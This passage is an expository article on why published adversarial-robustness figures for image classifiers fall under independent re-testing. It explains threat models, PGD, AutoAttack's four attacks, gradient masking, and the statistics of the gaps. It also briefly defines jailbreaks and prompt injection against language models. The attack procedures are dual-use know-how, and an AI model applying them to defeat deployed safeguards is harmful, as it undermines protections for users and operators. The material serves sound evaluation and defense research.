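# How far published adversarial robustness falls when others re-test it

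## What a robustness number claims and why a re-test usually lowers it

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct or safe outputs when someone alters its input to make it fail. Researchers study it in image classifiers, where changes too small for a person to notice can cause a wrong answer, and in language models. A paper that proposes a defense usually reports how often the defended model resists attack. Other researchers who attack the same defense usually measure a lower rate.

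Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a classifier that takes in several blurred and noisy copies of an image at once and combines the predictions of its inner layers using a voting rule called CrossMax. They reported that it classified about 72% of images correctly under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained the defense from its released code. This version scored 88.9% with no attack and 61.8% under AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks that the defenders had used. The 61.8% is the fair starting point because the larger models behind the 72% were not public. Attacks that Zhang and colleagues built for this defense lowered the same model's accuracy to 10.9%.

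### The terms of the claim

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. A threat model states what the attacker may change and by how much, what they may know, and what resources they may use. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

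The usual threat model for CIFAR-10 lets the attacker move anywhere in an "L-infinity ball of radius 8/255" around the original image. This means the attacker may change every color value of every pixel at once, each by up to 8 in either direction on a scale of 0 to 255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that researchers choose such a radius so that the true label stays the same throughout the ball.

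The attacker usually has white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model, its weights and the defense, but not of any random numbers the defense draws on each run. Security researchers assume this because a method rarely stays secret, and a model that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands a less informed one. The attack budget is the amount of queries, computation or human effort the attacker may use.

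Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right when an attacker works on each of them within the threat model. For a classifier $f$, test images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and a radius $\varepsilon$, the true value is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\big].$$

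The difficulty is that the claim must hold for every perturbation $\delta$ in the ball, so a single bad one is enough to count the image as lost.

Language-model researchers usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals achieved within a stated number of tries, as scored by a stated judge. The judge is the person or program that decides whether an output counts as a success. The goal may be a jailbreak, in which a user gets the model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse, or a prompt injection, in which text planted in data the model reads makes it act against its user. Image researchers also use the term, to mean one minus robust accuracy.

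Neither figure means much without an undefended baseline, which comes from running the same attack on the same model with the defense removed. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, measured 15% robust accuracy for a classifier that first compresses each image as a JPEG, and 0% without the compression. The apparent 15-point gain disappeared when they attacked the whole system, including the compression, and robust accuracy fell to 0%.

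### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Nobody can check "for every" by trying each case. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values with up to 17 permitted settings each, so one ball can hold up to $17^{3072}$, or about $10^{3780}$, images. Cleverer methods exist, but Croce and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method stays fast as the network grows. Testers instead run an attack that searches for a change that fools the network, and they report the share of images on which the attack fails.

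A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust on an image, because it may have missed an adversarial example, whereas anyone can verify a successful attack by running the model on the altered image. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a paper on machine learning in vote counting, reports that one standard attack left a network at 16% robust accuracy with a radius of 255/255. At that radius an attacker may replace the image with any other, so true robust accuracy has to be 0%. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check on the ensemble defense. They rebuilt the model's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original evaluation code on it. The code passed this test only 60% of the time.

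The images that survive an attack are the truly robust ones plus those for which the attack missed an adversarial example. Measured robust accuracy equals true robust accuracy plus the missed share, so it can be too high but never too low. Uesato and colleagues call the missed share the model's "obscurity" to the attack. They contrast this one-way bias with ordinary test accuracy, where sampling error can go in either direction. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe the same asymmetry in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, noting that an attacker has to show only one way through, while a defender has to show that there is none.

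Adding a second attack's results to the first's can lower a classifier's measured robustness but never raise it, because the second attack may find adversarial examples that the first missed. For example, if a classifier labels ten unmodified images correctly, and eight of them have an adversarial example within the allowed perturbation size, the classifier is robust on only two, but an attack that finds fewer than eight of those examples will give a higher count.

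| Test | Images it fools | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% |
| Attack B | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 60% |
| A and B, worst case per image | 1 to 7 | 30% |
| Exhaustive search | 1 to 8 | 20% |

Attack B looks weaker than attack A, but adding it lowers the measured robustness by another 20 points. The combined figure can't exceed the lower of the two individual figures, because an image counts as robust only if both attacks fail on it. The combined figure is still an upper bound on the true robustness, because image 8 has an adversarial example that neither attack found.

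In real evaluations, several attacks together leave lower robust accuracy than the best single attack. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues' two attacks left 11.3% and 13.8% separately, and 10.9% together. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran four attacks on a model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. One attack found no adversarial examples, the best left 20.44%, and all four together left 18.50%.

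A certified lower bound on true robust accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier has proved that no adversarial example exists within the radius. Fast verifiers use approximations and fail to certify many images that are in fact robust. Exact verifiers need far more computation, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes this trade-off as current.

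For small networks, the exact robustness can be computed, and it shows how far off both bounds can be. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, computed it for a classifier of handwritten digits at the large radius of 0.4, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. A strong attack gave an upper bound of 60.78%, an earlier certificate gave a lower bound of 37.51%, and the exact value was 51.02%. At a radius of 0.1, the same kind of attack overstated a similar network's robustness by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Certificates are also limited to the images in the test set, as Carlini and colleagues point out, and guarantee nothing about new images.

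### How attacks search, and what defeats them

The attack in that comparison was projected gradient descent (PGD), on which most attacks in the image literature build. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it as

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big).$$

The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model, with weights $\theta$, is about the true label $y$. Its gradient gives, for each color value, the direction that raises the loss. The attack moves every value by a small amount $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ pulls back any value that has left the permitted ball. An attacker repeats this for tens or thousands of steps, often from several random starting points. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single full-sized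 step from the original image.

Adversarial training defends a model by training it on attacks that are recomputed against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps per training image on CIFAR-10.

Other defenses make adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. Gradient masking, a property of some of these defenses, does this by making gradients useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues trace it to operations that have no usable gradient, to randomness that makes each gradient a noisy estimate, and to very long computations in which the gradient vanishes or explodes. Rounding can also cause it by accident. In one CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein examined, the computer rounded almost every entry of the gradient to zero, and PGD failed. Dividing the model's outputs by a constant, which changes none of its predictions, made the attack work.

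Whether a test detects masking depends largely on whether the tester looked for it. A static attack uses a fixed set of inputs, such as altered images computed once on another model. An adaptive attack is designed or optimized against the particular defense. AutoAttack lies in between, since it computes new perturbations for each model but always follows the same procedure. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) argue in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because they must be tuned to each defense.

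### What the gap measures

The gap is the reported robustness minus the robustness found on re-test, in percentage points, under the same threat model. For the ensemble defense, it is 61.8 − 10.9 = 50.9 points. Subtracting 10.9 from the published 72% would compare two different models.

Write $A$ for the true robust accuracy, $m_1$ for the share of images on which the first test missed an adversarial example, and $m_2$ for the share that the re-test missed. Then

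$$\text{gap}=(A+m_1)-(A+m_2)=m_1-m_2.$$

The original paper overstated its result by $m_1$, and since $m_2$ is never negative, the overstatement is at least as large as the gap. On the same model and the same images, the gap is negative only if the re-test misses more than the original test did. Re-testers can rule this out by including the original attack in their set and taking the worst case for each image. Croce and Hein did not do this, and one of the 49 non-randomized models they tested scored 52.84%, above the reported 52.81%. The original evaluation had run PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

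Chance can affect the result when testers use different images or only a few. Zhang and colleagues used 100, so their figure of about 11% has a sampling error of about three points. An error that size hardly matters for a gap of 50.9 points, but it could explain a gap of two.

The true accuracy $A$ drops out of the formula, so the gap is a poor measure of how good a defense is. Mądry and colleagues tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model in several ways and found 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. If they had published only the FGSM figure, a re-test with twenty steps of PGD would have shown a gap of 10.3 points for the same model. A large gap occurs only when the defense leaves adversarial examples in place and the first test is too weak to find them, so a useless defense that was tested well the first time has no gap.

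### Weak attacks, faulty evaluations and changed threat models

The ensemble defense's published and re-tested figures differed because the original attack was weak. AutoAttack ran as intended but missed many adversarial examples that other attacks found. Zhang and colleagues used only existing techniques to lower the CIFAR-10 figure from 61.8%. Plain PGD with 500 steps gave 54.0%. They then computed perturbations on a copy of the model that used a simple average in place of CrossMax, applied them to the real defense and got 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over many random draws gave 27.5%, and more steps with a different loss gave 11.3%.

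An evaluation is faulty when its procedure is wrong, however strong the attack. Croce and colleagues fault an earlier benchmark for, among other things, averaging results over attacks when it should have taken the worst case. In the ten-image example, that mistake would raise the reported robustness from 30% to 55%.

Re-tests can also contain errors, as happened when Zhang and three co-authors reported in the first version of their paper that the ensemble defense's robustness had fallen to nearly zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the result to a bug. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error and published corrected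 figures of 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on the hundred-class CIFAR-100. Fort's own attack, which stayed within the limit and was run on a stronger version of the defense, gave a preliminary figure of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, compared with about 48% in the defense paper. Most of the drop therefore remained after the correction. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished images to disk and check them with a separate script.

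The bug had changed the threat model by accident, but a re-test that changes it on purpose is also unfair. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a defense paper claims robustness to changes of a certain total size, an attack that instead limits the change to each pixel may reveal something useful about the defense but does not break it. This report excludes such results from the gap between published and re-tested robustness.

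Fort also questioned the 8/255 limit. He showed a lecture audience two images that his attack had altered within the limit. The model classified the altered house as a road and the altered sea as a mountain, and the audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly gave the same answers. If changes within the limit can alter an image's true label, some attacks counted as successful did not produce adversarial examples, and the measured robust accuracy is too low. Two images and a short list of answers cannot establish how often that happens. Some of the perturbations that Zhang and colleagues produced resembled the new class, and others did not appear to.

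## Re-testing image classifiers with one fixed set of attacks

AutoAttack, on which the ensemble defense scored 61.8%, runs the same four attacks on every image classifier. The tester supplies the model, the labeled images and the limit on the perturbation, and all other settings stay fixed. Croce and Hein built it because even researchers who tried to follow published evaluation guidelines had overstated the robustness of their defenses. They attributed this to the lack of a test that worked without being tuned to each new defense.

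Most of those papers had used only PGD or a weaker version of it. Croce and Hein found that PGD can miss adversarial examples because it keeps the same step size throughout and because it usually maximizes the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish. They changed both, and they added two existing attacks that search in other ways.

### The problem with a fixed step size

The best step size for PGD varies between models. Long steps cross the permitted ball quickly but overshoot good points, while short steps climb steadily but may never leave the neighborhood of the starting point. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 100 steps with five restarts, using step sizes that were multiples of the radius $\varepsilon$. On a CIFAR-10 model by Mustafa and colleagues, steps of $\varepsilon/10$ left 17.04% robust accuracy and steps of $2\varepsilon$ left 4.39%. On a model by Chan and colleagues the order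 reversed, with 1.89% for the short steps and 9.67% for the long ones. Using only the short steps would have overstated the first model's robustness by about 13 points, and using only the long steps would have overstated the second's by about 8.

Running PGD for longer doesn't solve this. In runs of 1,000 steps, the loss leveled off after a few iterations, except at extremely small step sizes, which gave no better results in the end. A large number of PGD steps therefore doesn't show that an attack was strong.

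### How Auto-PGD chooses its steps

Auto-PGD, the replacement, needs only a total number of iterations. It starts with long steps that explore the whole ball and shortens them when progress stalls. With step size $\eta$ and loss $L$, one iteration under the L-infinity threat model is

$$z^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\eta\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(x^{t})\big),$$

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+0.75\,(z^{t+1}-x^{t})+0.25\,(x^{t}-x^{t-1})\big).$$

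The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second line moves the image three quarters of the way along that step and adds a quarter of the previous iteration's movement. This added movement, called momentum, keeps the search from changing direction too abruptly while the steps are long.

The step size starts at $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the ball, so one PGD step can move a color value from one edge of its permitted range to the other. The attack re-evaluates the step size at fixed checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the iterations, and each interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6 points. For 100 iterations, the checkpoints are at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

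At a checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

At iteration 22, for example, the 75% rule halves the step size unless at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. That rule alone would miss a search that goes in circles, where the loss repeatedly rises slightly three times and then falls sharply once. The condition on the highest loss catches this.

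Each time the attack halves its step size, it returns to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there. Shorter steps cover a smaller region, so it makes sense to search near the best point found. If the attack halves the step size at each of the first seven checkpoints, it shrinks from $2\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon/64$, which is an eighth of one color level at a radius of 8/255.

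Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, using three step sizes with and without momentum. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD reduced robust accuracy further than the best of the six on 32 of 43 models. The average difference was small, with 54.00% robust accuracy under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the best single PGD setting. Auto-PGD's main benefit is that the tester doesn't have to find the right step size for each model. On most of the models where Auto-PGD did worse, PGD worked best with steps of $2\varepsilon$. Croce and Hein suspect gradient masking in these models, and they compare PGD with such long steps to an informed random search.

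### Cross-entropy and the scale of the logits

A classifier gives each class a raw score, or logit, and converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

When the model is almost certain of the right answer, $p_y$ is close to 1 and all the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term in the gradient is close to 0. The L-infinity attack needs only the gradient's sign, so it could still use a tiny gradient, but if the computer rounds the gradient to zero, there is no sign to use.

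Anyone can cause this rounding by multiplying all the logits by a large constant, which leaves the predictions and the adversarial examples unchanged. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, is unaffected by the multiplication:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}.$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose the logits are 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the true class has logit 4. The DLR loss is then $-(4-3)/(4-1)=-1/3$. Multiplying all four logits by 100 gives the same loss, $-(400-300)/(400-100)=-1/3$.

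| | Logits 4, 3, 1, 0 | Logits 400, 300, 100, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class | 0.696 | 1 after rounding |
| Cross-entropy weight on the true class's gradient | −0.304 | 0 after rounding |
| Cross-entropy weight on the runner-up's gradient | 0.256 | about $2^{-144}$ |
| DLR loss | −1/3 | −1/3 |

Single-precision arithmetic, which most models use, covers exponents from roughly −127 to 127. The runner-up's weight of $2^{-144}$ lies outside that range and becomes zero, as do the weights of the two remaining classes. PGD on the cross-entropy loss then has no gradient to follow, even though the runner-up is as close to overtaking the true class as before.

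The DLR loss lies between −1 and 0 when the model is right and is positive only when it is wrong. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the loss, because its numerator and denominator are differences between logits. Dividing by the gap between the first and third classes favors images on which the top two classes are close together and well ahead of the rest, where a small change can alter the prediction.

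The scale of the logits greatly affected the measured robustness of one published defense. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) attacked a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network that Pang and colleagues had trained with a new loss. PGD on the cross-entropy loss left 90.2% robust accuracy. After Croce and Hein divided the logits by a million, the same attack left 12.9%, and with a longer step it left 2.5%. Both faults of ordinary PGD had therefore inflated the first figure. Pang and colleagues had already noticed that cross-entropy worked badly on this network, so they used their own loss in the attack instead and reported 31.4%, which was still far too high.

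Across the 43 models, switching Auto-PGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average robust accuracy from 54.00% to 48.53%, a much larger change than adjusting the step size made. An older loss that subtracts the true class's logit from the highest other logit did nearly as well on average, at 49.46%. But it was less dependable, since it was up to 21 points worse than DLR on one model and never more than 5 points better.

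### Aiming at one wrong class at a time

AutoAttack uses the DLR loss in a targeted form, which pushes the image toward a chosen wrong class $t$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t=-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{\pi_1}-\tfrac12(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}.$$

The denominator has to change because the original one would equal the numerator when the image is correctly classified and the target is the third-ranked class. The loss would then stay at −1 whatever the attack did. The attack runs separately for each target, and any misclassification counts as a success, even into a class other than the target.

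On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version of the attack reduced robust accuracy more than the untargeted one in 35 of 36 cases. A model by Zhang and Xu had 49.40% robust accuracy under the untargeted version and 37.54% under the targeted one. Part of the difference may come from extra computation, since the targeted attack ran nine times per image and the untargeted one five times.

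### What FAB and Square Attack add

Both versions of Auto-PGD follow the gradient of a loss inside a ball of fixed radius. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) instead looks for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the image. If that change is within the radius, the attack counts as successful.

At each iteration, FAB approximates the boundary between the true class $c$ and every other class $l$ by a flat surface. With logits $f_c$ and $f_l$, the distance from the current image to that surface, under the L-infinity measure, is

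$$d_l=\frac{|f_l(x)-f_c(x)|}{\|\nabla f_l(x)-\nabla f_c(x)\|_1}.$$

FAB finds the points on the nearest surface that are closest to the current image and to the original image. It moves to a weighted average of the two, which lets it approach the boundary while staying close to the original. Once the model's prediction changes, FAB moves a tenth of the way back toward the original and continues from there, so the changes to the image get smaller and smaller.

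Multiplying the logits by 100 also multiplies the numerator and denominator of $d_l$ by 100, so FAB gives the same result. On the network by Pang and colleagues, FAB reduced robust accuracy to 0.3% without rescaling or tuning. The untargeted form needs a gradient for every class, which takes a lot of computation for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. AutoAttack therefore uses a targeted version that considers only the boundary between the true class and one other class.

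FAB still depends on gradients, so AutoAttack also includes an attack that uses none. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, describe a random search that needs only the model's output scores. Under the L-infinity limit, it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each color channel of each stripe up or down by the full $\varepsilon$ at random.
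2. Pick a square at a random position and, in each color channel, shift the whole square to the upper or lower limit.
3. Keep the change if it reduces the true class's lead over the best other class, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the model makes a mistake or the queries run out.

In AutoAttack the first squares cover about 80% of the image, and the attack halves this share at set points. On a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, the side of the square shrinks from 29 pixels to 4 over 5,000 queries. Stripes and squares suit the attack because the filters in convolutional networks are particularly sensitive to them. The search only compares scores before and after each change, so gradient masking has no effect on it.

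### Combining the four attacks

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, which is the worst-case rule from the ten-image example. Croce and Hein (2020), in *AutoAttack*, the documentation for their code, give these standard settings:

| Attack | Runs per image | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, untargeted | 1 | 100 iterations |
| Auto-PGD on DLR, targeted | 9 target classes | 100 iterations each |
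| FAB, targeted | 9 target classes | 100 iterations each |
| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 queries |

Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10. On datasets with more classes, the targets are the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. Each iteration takes two passes through the network for Auto-PGD and three for FAB, so an image that survives all four attacks takes about 9,700 passes. To save time, the code runs the attacks in the order of the table and gives each one only the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier attacks. The final count is the same as if every attack had run on every image.

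Each attack did badly on at least one of the 49 non-randomized models in the original evaluation. Cross-entropy Auto-PGD did worst on the 110-layer network by Pang and colleagues. Square Attack did worst on an earlier defense from the same group, a set of three networks tested at a smaller radius of 0.02. FAB and targeted DLR both did worst on the model by Xiao and colleagues, the one with the reported 52.4% mentioned earlier. Its output jumps abruptly as the image changes, so its gradients are of little help.

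| Attack | Model on which it did worst | Robust accuracy it left | Left by the best single attack | Left by all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Pang and colleagues, 110 layers | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Xiao and colleagues | 32.34% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| FAB, targeted | Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Square Attack | Pang and colleagues, three networks | 88.55% | 0.01% | 0.00% |

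Croce and Hein give Square Attack's worst shortfall as 70 points in their text, but it is 88.5 in their results for the three networks. Targeted DLR was the most reliable of the four attacks, never falling more than 12 points behind the best one. A tester who used only one of the other three could have rated a model with almost no robustness as highly robust, or overestimated a model's robustness by nearly 60 points.

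The combined figures are still only upper bounds, because attacks run on a fixed budget can miss adversarial examples. The standard test gave the model by Xiao and colleagues a robust accuracy of 18.50%. When Croce and Hein ran Square Attack on 500 images with a larger budget of 10,000 queries and ten restarts, robust accuracy fell to 8.0%, so the standard figure was about 10 points too high.

On many models, most of the computation does not change the result. In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, adding the attacks one at a time. For three adversarially trained models, the two Auto-PGD attacks found all or nearly all of the adversarial examples that the full set found. On one of these models, they found adversarial examples for 32.2% of the images with about 1,440 passes per image. Adding FAB and Square Attack raised the number of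 passes to about 6,680 without finding any more. On the fourth model, which used the defense by Xiao and colleagues, FAB also found no more, but Square Attack raised the share of images with adversarial examples from 75.6% to 86.5%.

Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two Auto-PGD attacks on standard robust models and using the full set when gradient masking is suspected. This saves a lot of computation, but someone re-testing an unfamiliar defense often doesn't know whether it masks gradients. The recommendation also may not carry over to other datasets. On handwritten digits, Croce and Hein found that Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks, or tied for strongest, on all nine models. It lowered the accuracy of a model by Jang and colleagues to 88.00%, while the next strongest attack lowered it to 93.56%.

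### Changes for randomized models

Some defenses add random noise or random choices each time the model runs. Besides making each gradient noisy, this means that an altered image that fools the model once may fail the next time. For these models, Croce and Hein changed the attacks in several ways:

- Auto-PGD averages 20 gradients at the same point before each step and uses the untargeted losses.
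- Square Attack keeps a change only if it improves the average result of 20 runs of the model. Because this is slow, it stops after 1,000 iterations.
- FAB drops out, because it returns images so close to the boundary that a little randomness can make the model right again.

They ran the model five times on each altered image and reported the average accuracy. For each original image, they kept the altered version that the model got wrong most often.

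Cross-entropy did better than DLR on all nine randomized models, whereas DLR usually did better on the others. Cross-entropy keeps lowering the model's confidence in the true class even after the image is misclassified, which helps because a randomized model may classify a barely misclassified image correctly on the next run. Combining attacks still lowered accuracy further. On one defense, accuracy was 48.81% and 49.37% under the two Auto-PGD attacks, 78.61% under Square Attack, and 45.56% under the combination.

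The version for randomized models in the released code contains only the two Auto-PGD attacks, with 20 gradients per step. Both attacks follow gradients, so if a paper's defense also masks gradients, a test with this version may miss the masking that Square Attack could expose.

### A minimum standard

Croce and Hein argue that AutoAttack should be the minimum test for any new defense, because it needs no tuning and gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for almost every model they tried. They do not present it as the ultimate attack. In September 2021 they added automatic checks to the code to flag models for which the standard version may be unsuitable or too weak. A good score means that a defense has withstood four particular attacks with a limited budget, so attacks designed for that defense may still break it, as happened to the ensemble defense.

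Other general-purpose tests can find more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, wrote a program that builds a set of attacks from a pool based on AutoAttack's components. It repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that fool the most additional images per extra step. They built one set for each of two perturbation measures, using a single CIFAR-10 model each time, and ran the sets unchanged on 45 leading defenses. The results were equal to or lower than those of earlier sets, including AutoAttack, in all but one case, and lower than any previously known figure in 29 cases. Liu and colleagues also describe their sets as minimal tests.

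Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) write in *Adversarial Frontiers* that AutoAttack remains the common standard. They object that it measures robustness at only one radius, although a model that leads at that radius may fall behind at a larger one. They add that it doesn't show how far its result is from the worst case, and that testers cannot use extra computation to get a tighter estimate. Their sets of attacks search for the smallest change that fools the model and come in several sizes, with larger query budgets giving tighter estimates. Under the L-infinity limit, these sets matched or beat AutoAttack on up to 10 of 13 defenses.

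## How large the gap was across published image defenses

When Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack, they also measured how far published robustness figures were from the results of an independent test. They tested models from 35 papers and knew of no larger independent evaluation of defenses. Their tables have 58 entries, each for one model attacked at one radius, so a paper can have several. Deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same image, account for 49 entries, and randomized models account for the other 9. The defenses date from 2018 to 2020, and all the figures are as of 2020.

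### How Croce and Hein obtained the models

For 42 of the 49 deterministic entries, Croce and Hein used a model that the defenders had made public. They got four more directly from the defenders and trained the remaining three themselves from the defenders' code. Of the nine randomized models, six were public and three came directly from the defenders.

Croce and Hein also requested models from several research groups that did not reply and from others that could supply neither a model nor code. They don't name these groups or give their number. If researchers with weak defenses were less willing to share them, the measured gaps understate the gaps across all published defenses, but nobody has data on this.

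### The distribution of the gaps

Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper reported in 48 of the 49 deterministic entries. The exception, mentioned earlier, scored 0.03 points above its reported figure. The gap was over 10 points in 13 entries and over 30 points in 8. Across all entries, the reported figure exceeded the re-tested one by a median of 3.9 points and a mean of 10.6.

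| Gap in points | Entries |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | 5 |
| 1 to 2 | 5 |
| 2 to 4 | 15 |
| 4 to 7 | 10 |
| 7 to 10 | 1 |
| 10 to 20 | 2 |
| 20 to 30 | 3 |
| Over 30 | 8 |

The mean is far above the median because the 13 largest gaps, which average 30.8 points, make up 77% of the total. The other 36 average 3.2 points. Subtracting the mean of 10.6 points from every published figure would give a poor estimate for nearly all of them, since only two of the 49 gaps lie between 7 and 15 points.

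Six of the 13 entries with large gaps had about 1% robust accuracy or less when re-tested. The other seven kept between 18.5% and 43.5%. A gap can't be larger than the reported figure, so a defense that reported low robust accuracy can fall to zero and still have a fairly small gap. For example, the model by Chan and colleagues fell from 15.5% to 0.26%, a gap of only 15.2 points.

The gaps also differed between threat models. Most entries use L-infinity, and six use L2, which limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images.

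| Setting | Entries | Median gap | Largest gap | Gaps over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 25 | 4.0 | 40.0 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, other radii | 6 | 16.9 | 33.9 | 3 |
| Handwritten digits, L-infinity, 0.3 | 9 | 2.8 | 64.3 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, L-infinity | 3 | 5.8 | 9.2 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, L2 | 6 | 1.0 | 6.8 | 0 |

The gaps on handwritten digits look small partly because they are measured in percentage points of accuracy. Most of these models had a reported robust accuracy above 90%, so a gap of a few points can be large relative to the error rate. For one model by Atzmon and colleagues, the reported accuracy was 97.35% and the re-tested accuracy was 90.85%. That is a gap of 6.5 points, but the share of images on which the model failed more than tripled, from 2.65% to 9.15%.

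One digit model's reported robustness of 96.38% was between 2.4 and 3.1 points too high. AutoAttack gave an upper bound of 93.96%. The developers had trained the model so that a verifier could prove its robustness, and the verifier gave a lower bound of 93.32%. For the other entries, the measured gap is only the minimum overstatement.

### Why some defenses lost 3 points and others lost 30

The split is clearest on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where 16 of the 25 models had gaps below 6 points and the other 9 had gaps above 11. Most of the 16 used adversarial training or a variation on it. Carmon and colleagues added extra training data, while other groups reduced the computation it required or began with a pre-trained network. The exceptions include two models by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who penalized the curvature of the loss. Those models lost 2.6 and 2.9 points.

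Of the 13 large gaps across all 49 entries, eight belong to defenses based mainly on other ideas, such as a new loss, a new activation function or a constraint on the network's internal features. Seven of these entries lost between 15 and 64 points. The eighth, which combined the new loss by Pang and colleagues with adversarial training, lost 11.5 points. Adversarial training helped the same group's set of three networks much less, and that combination kept only 1.02%.

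The other five large gaps, from 23 to 40 points, belong to variants of adversarial training. The label "adversarially trained" is therefore not enough to tell which figures will hold up. These variants changed how the training attacks were made. Ordinary adversarial training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y),$$

in which the attacker raises the same loss that the training then lowers. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, replaced the inner maximization. Their method takes a batch of images and changes all of them together, so that the network's outputs for the altered batch move as far as possible from its outputs for the original batch. It measures this by the lowest total cost of matching one set of outputs to the other. The true labels play no part until the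 model trains on the altered images.

Zhang and Wang's defense had a reported robust accuracy of 60.6% but scored 36.64% under AutoAttack. They wanted to prevent "label leaking", in which the perturbation is so closely tied to the true label that the network can infer the label from it. They also argued that attacks aimed at the decision boundary neglect other useful directions. But their method never trains the model on the perturbation that most raises its own loss.

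In *RayS*, Chen and Gu (2020) re-tested this defense and two others from the same group of five, sensible adversarial training and adversarial interpolation. Sensible adversarial training stops each training attack as soon as it fools the model. Adversarial interpolation trains on interpolated images paired with altered labels. For comparison, they also attacked an ordinary adversarially trained model and TRADES, an established variant that balances robustness against accuracy.

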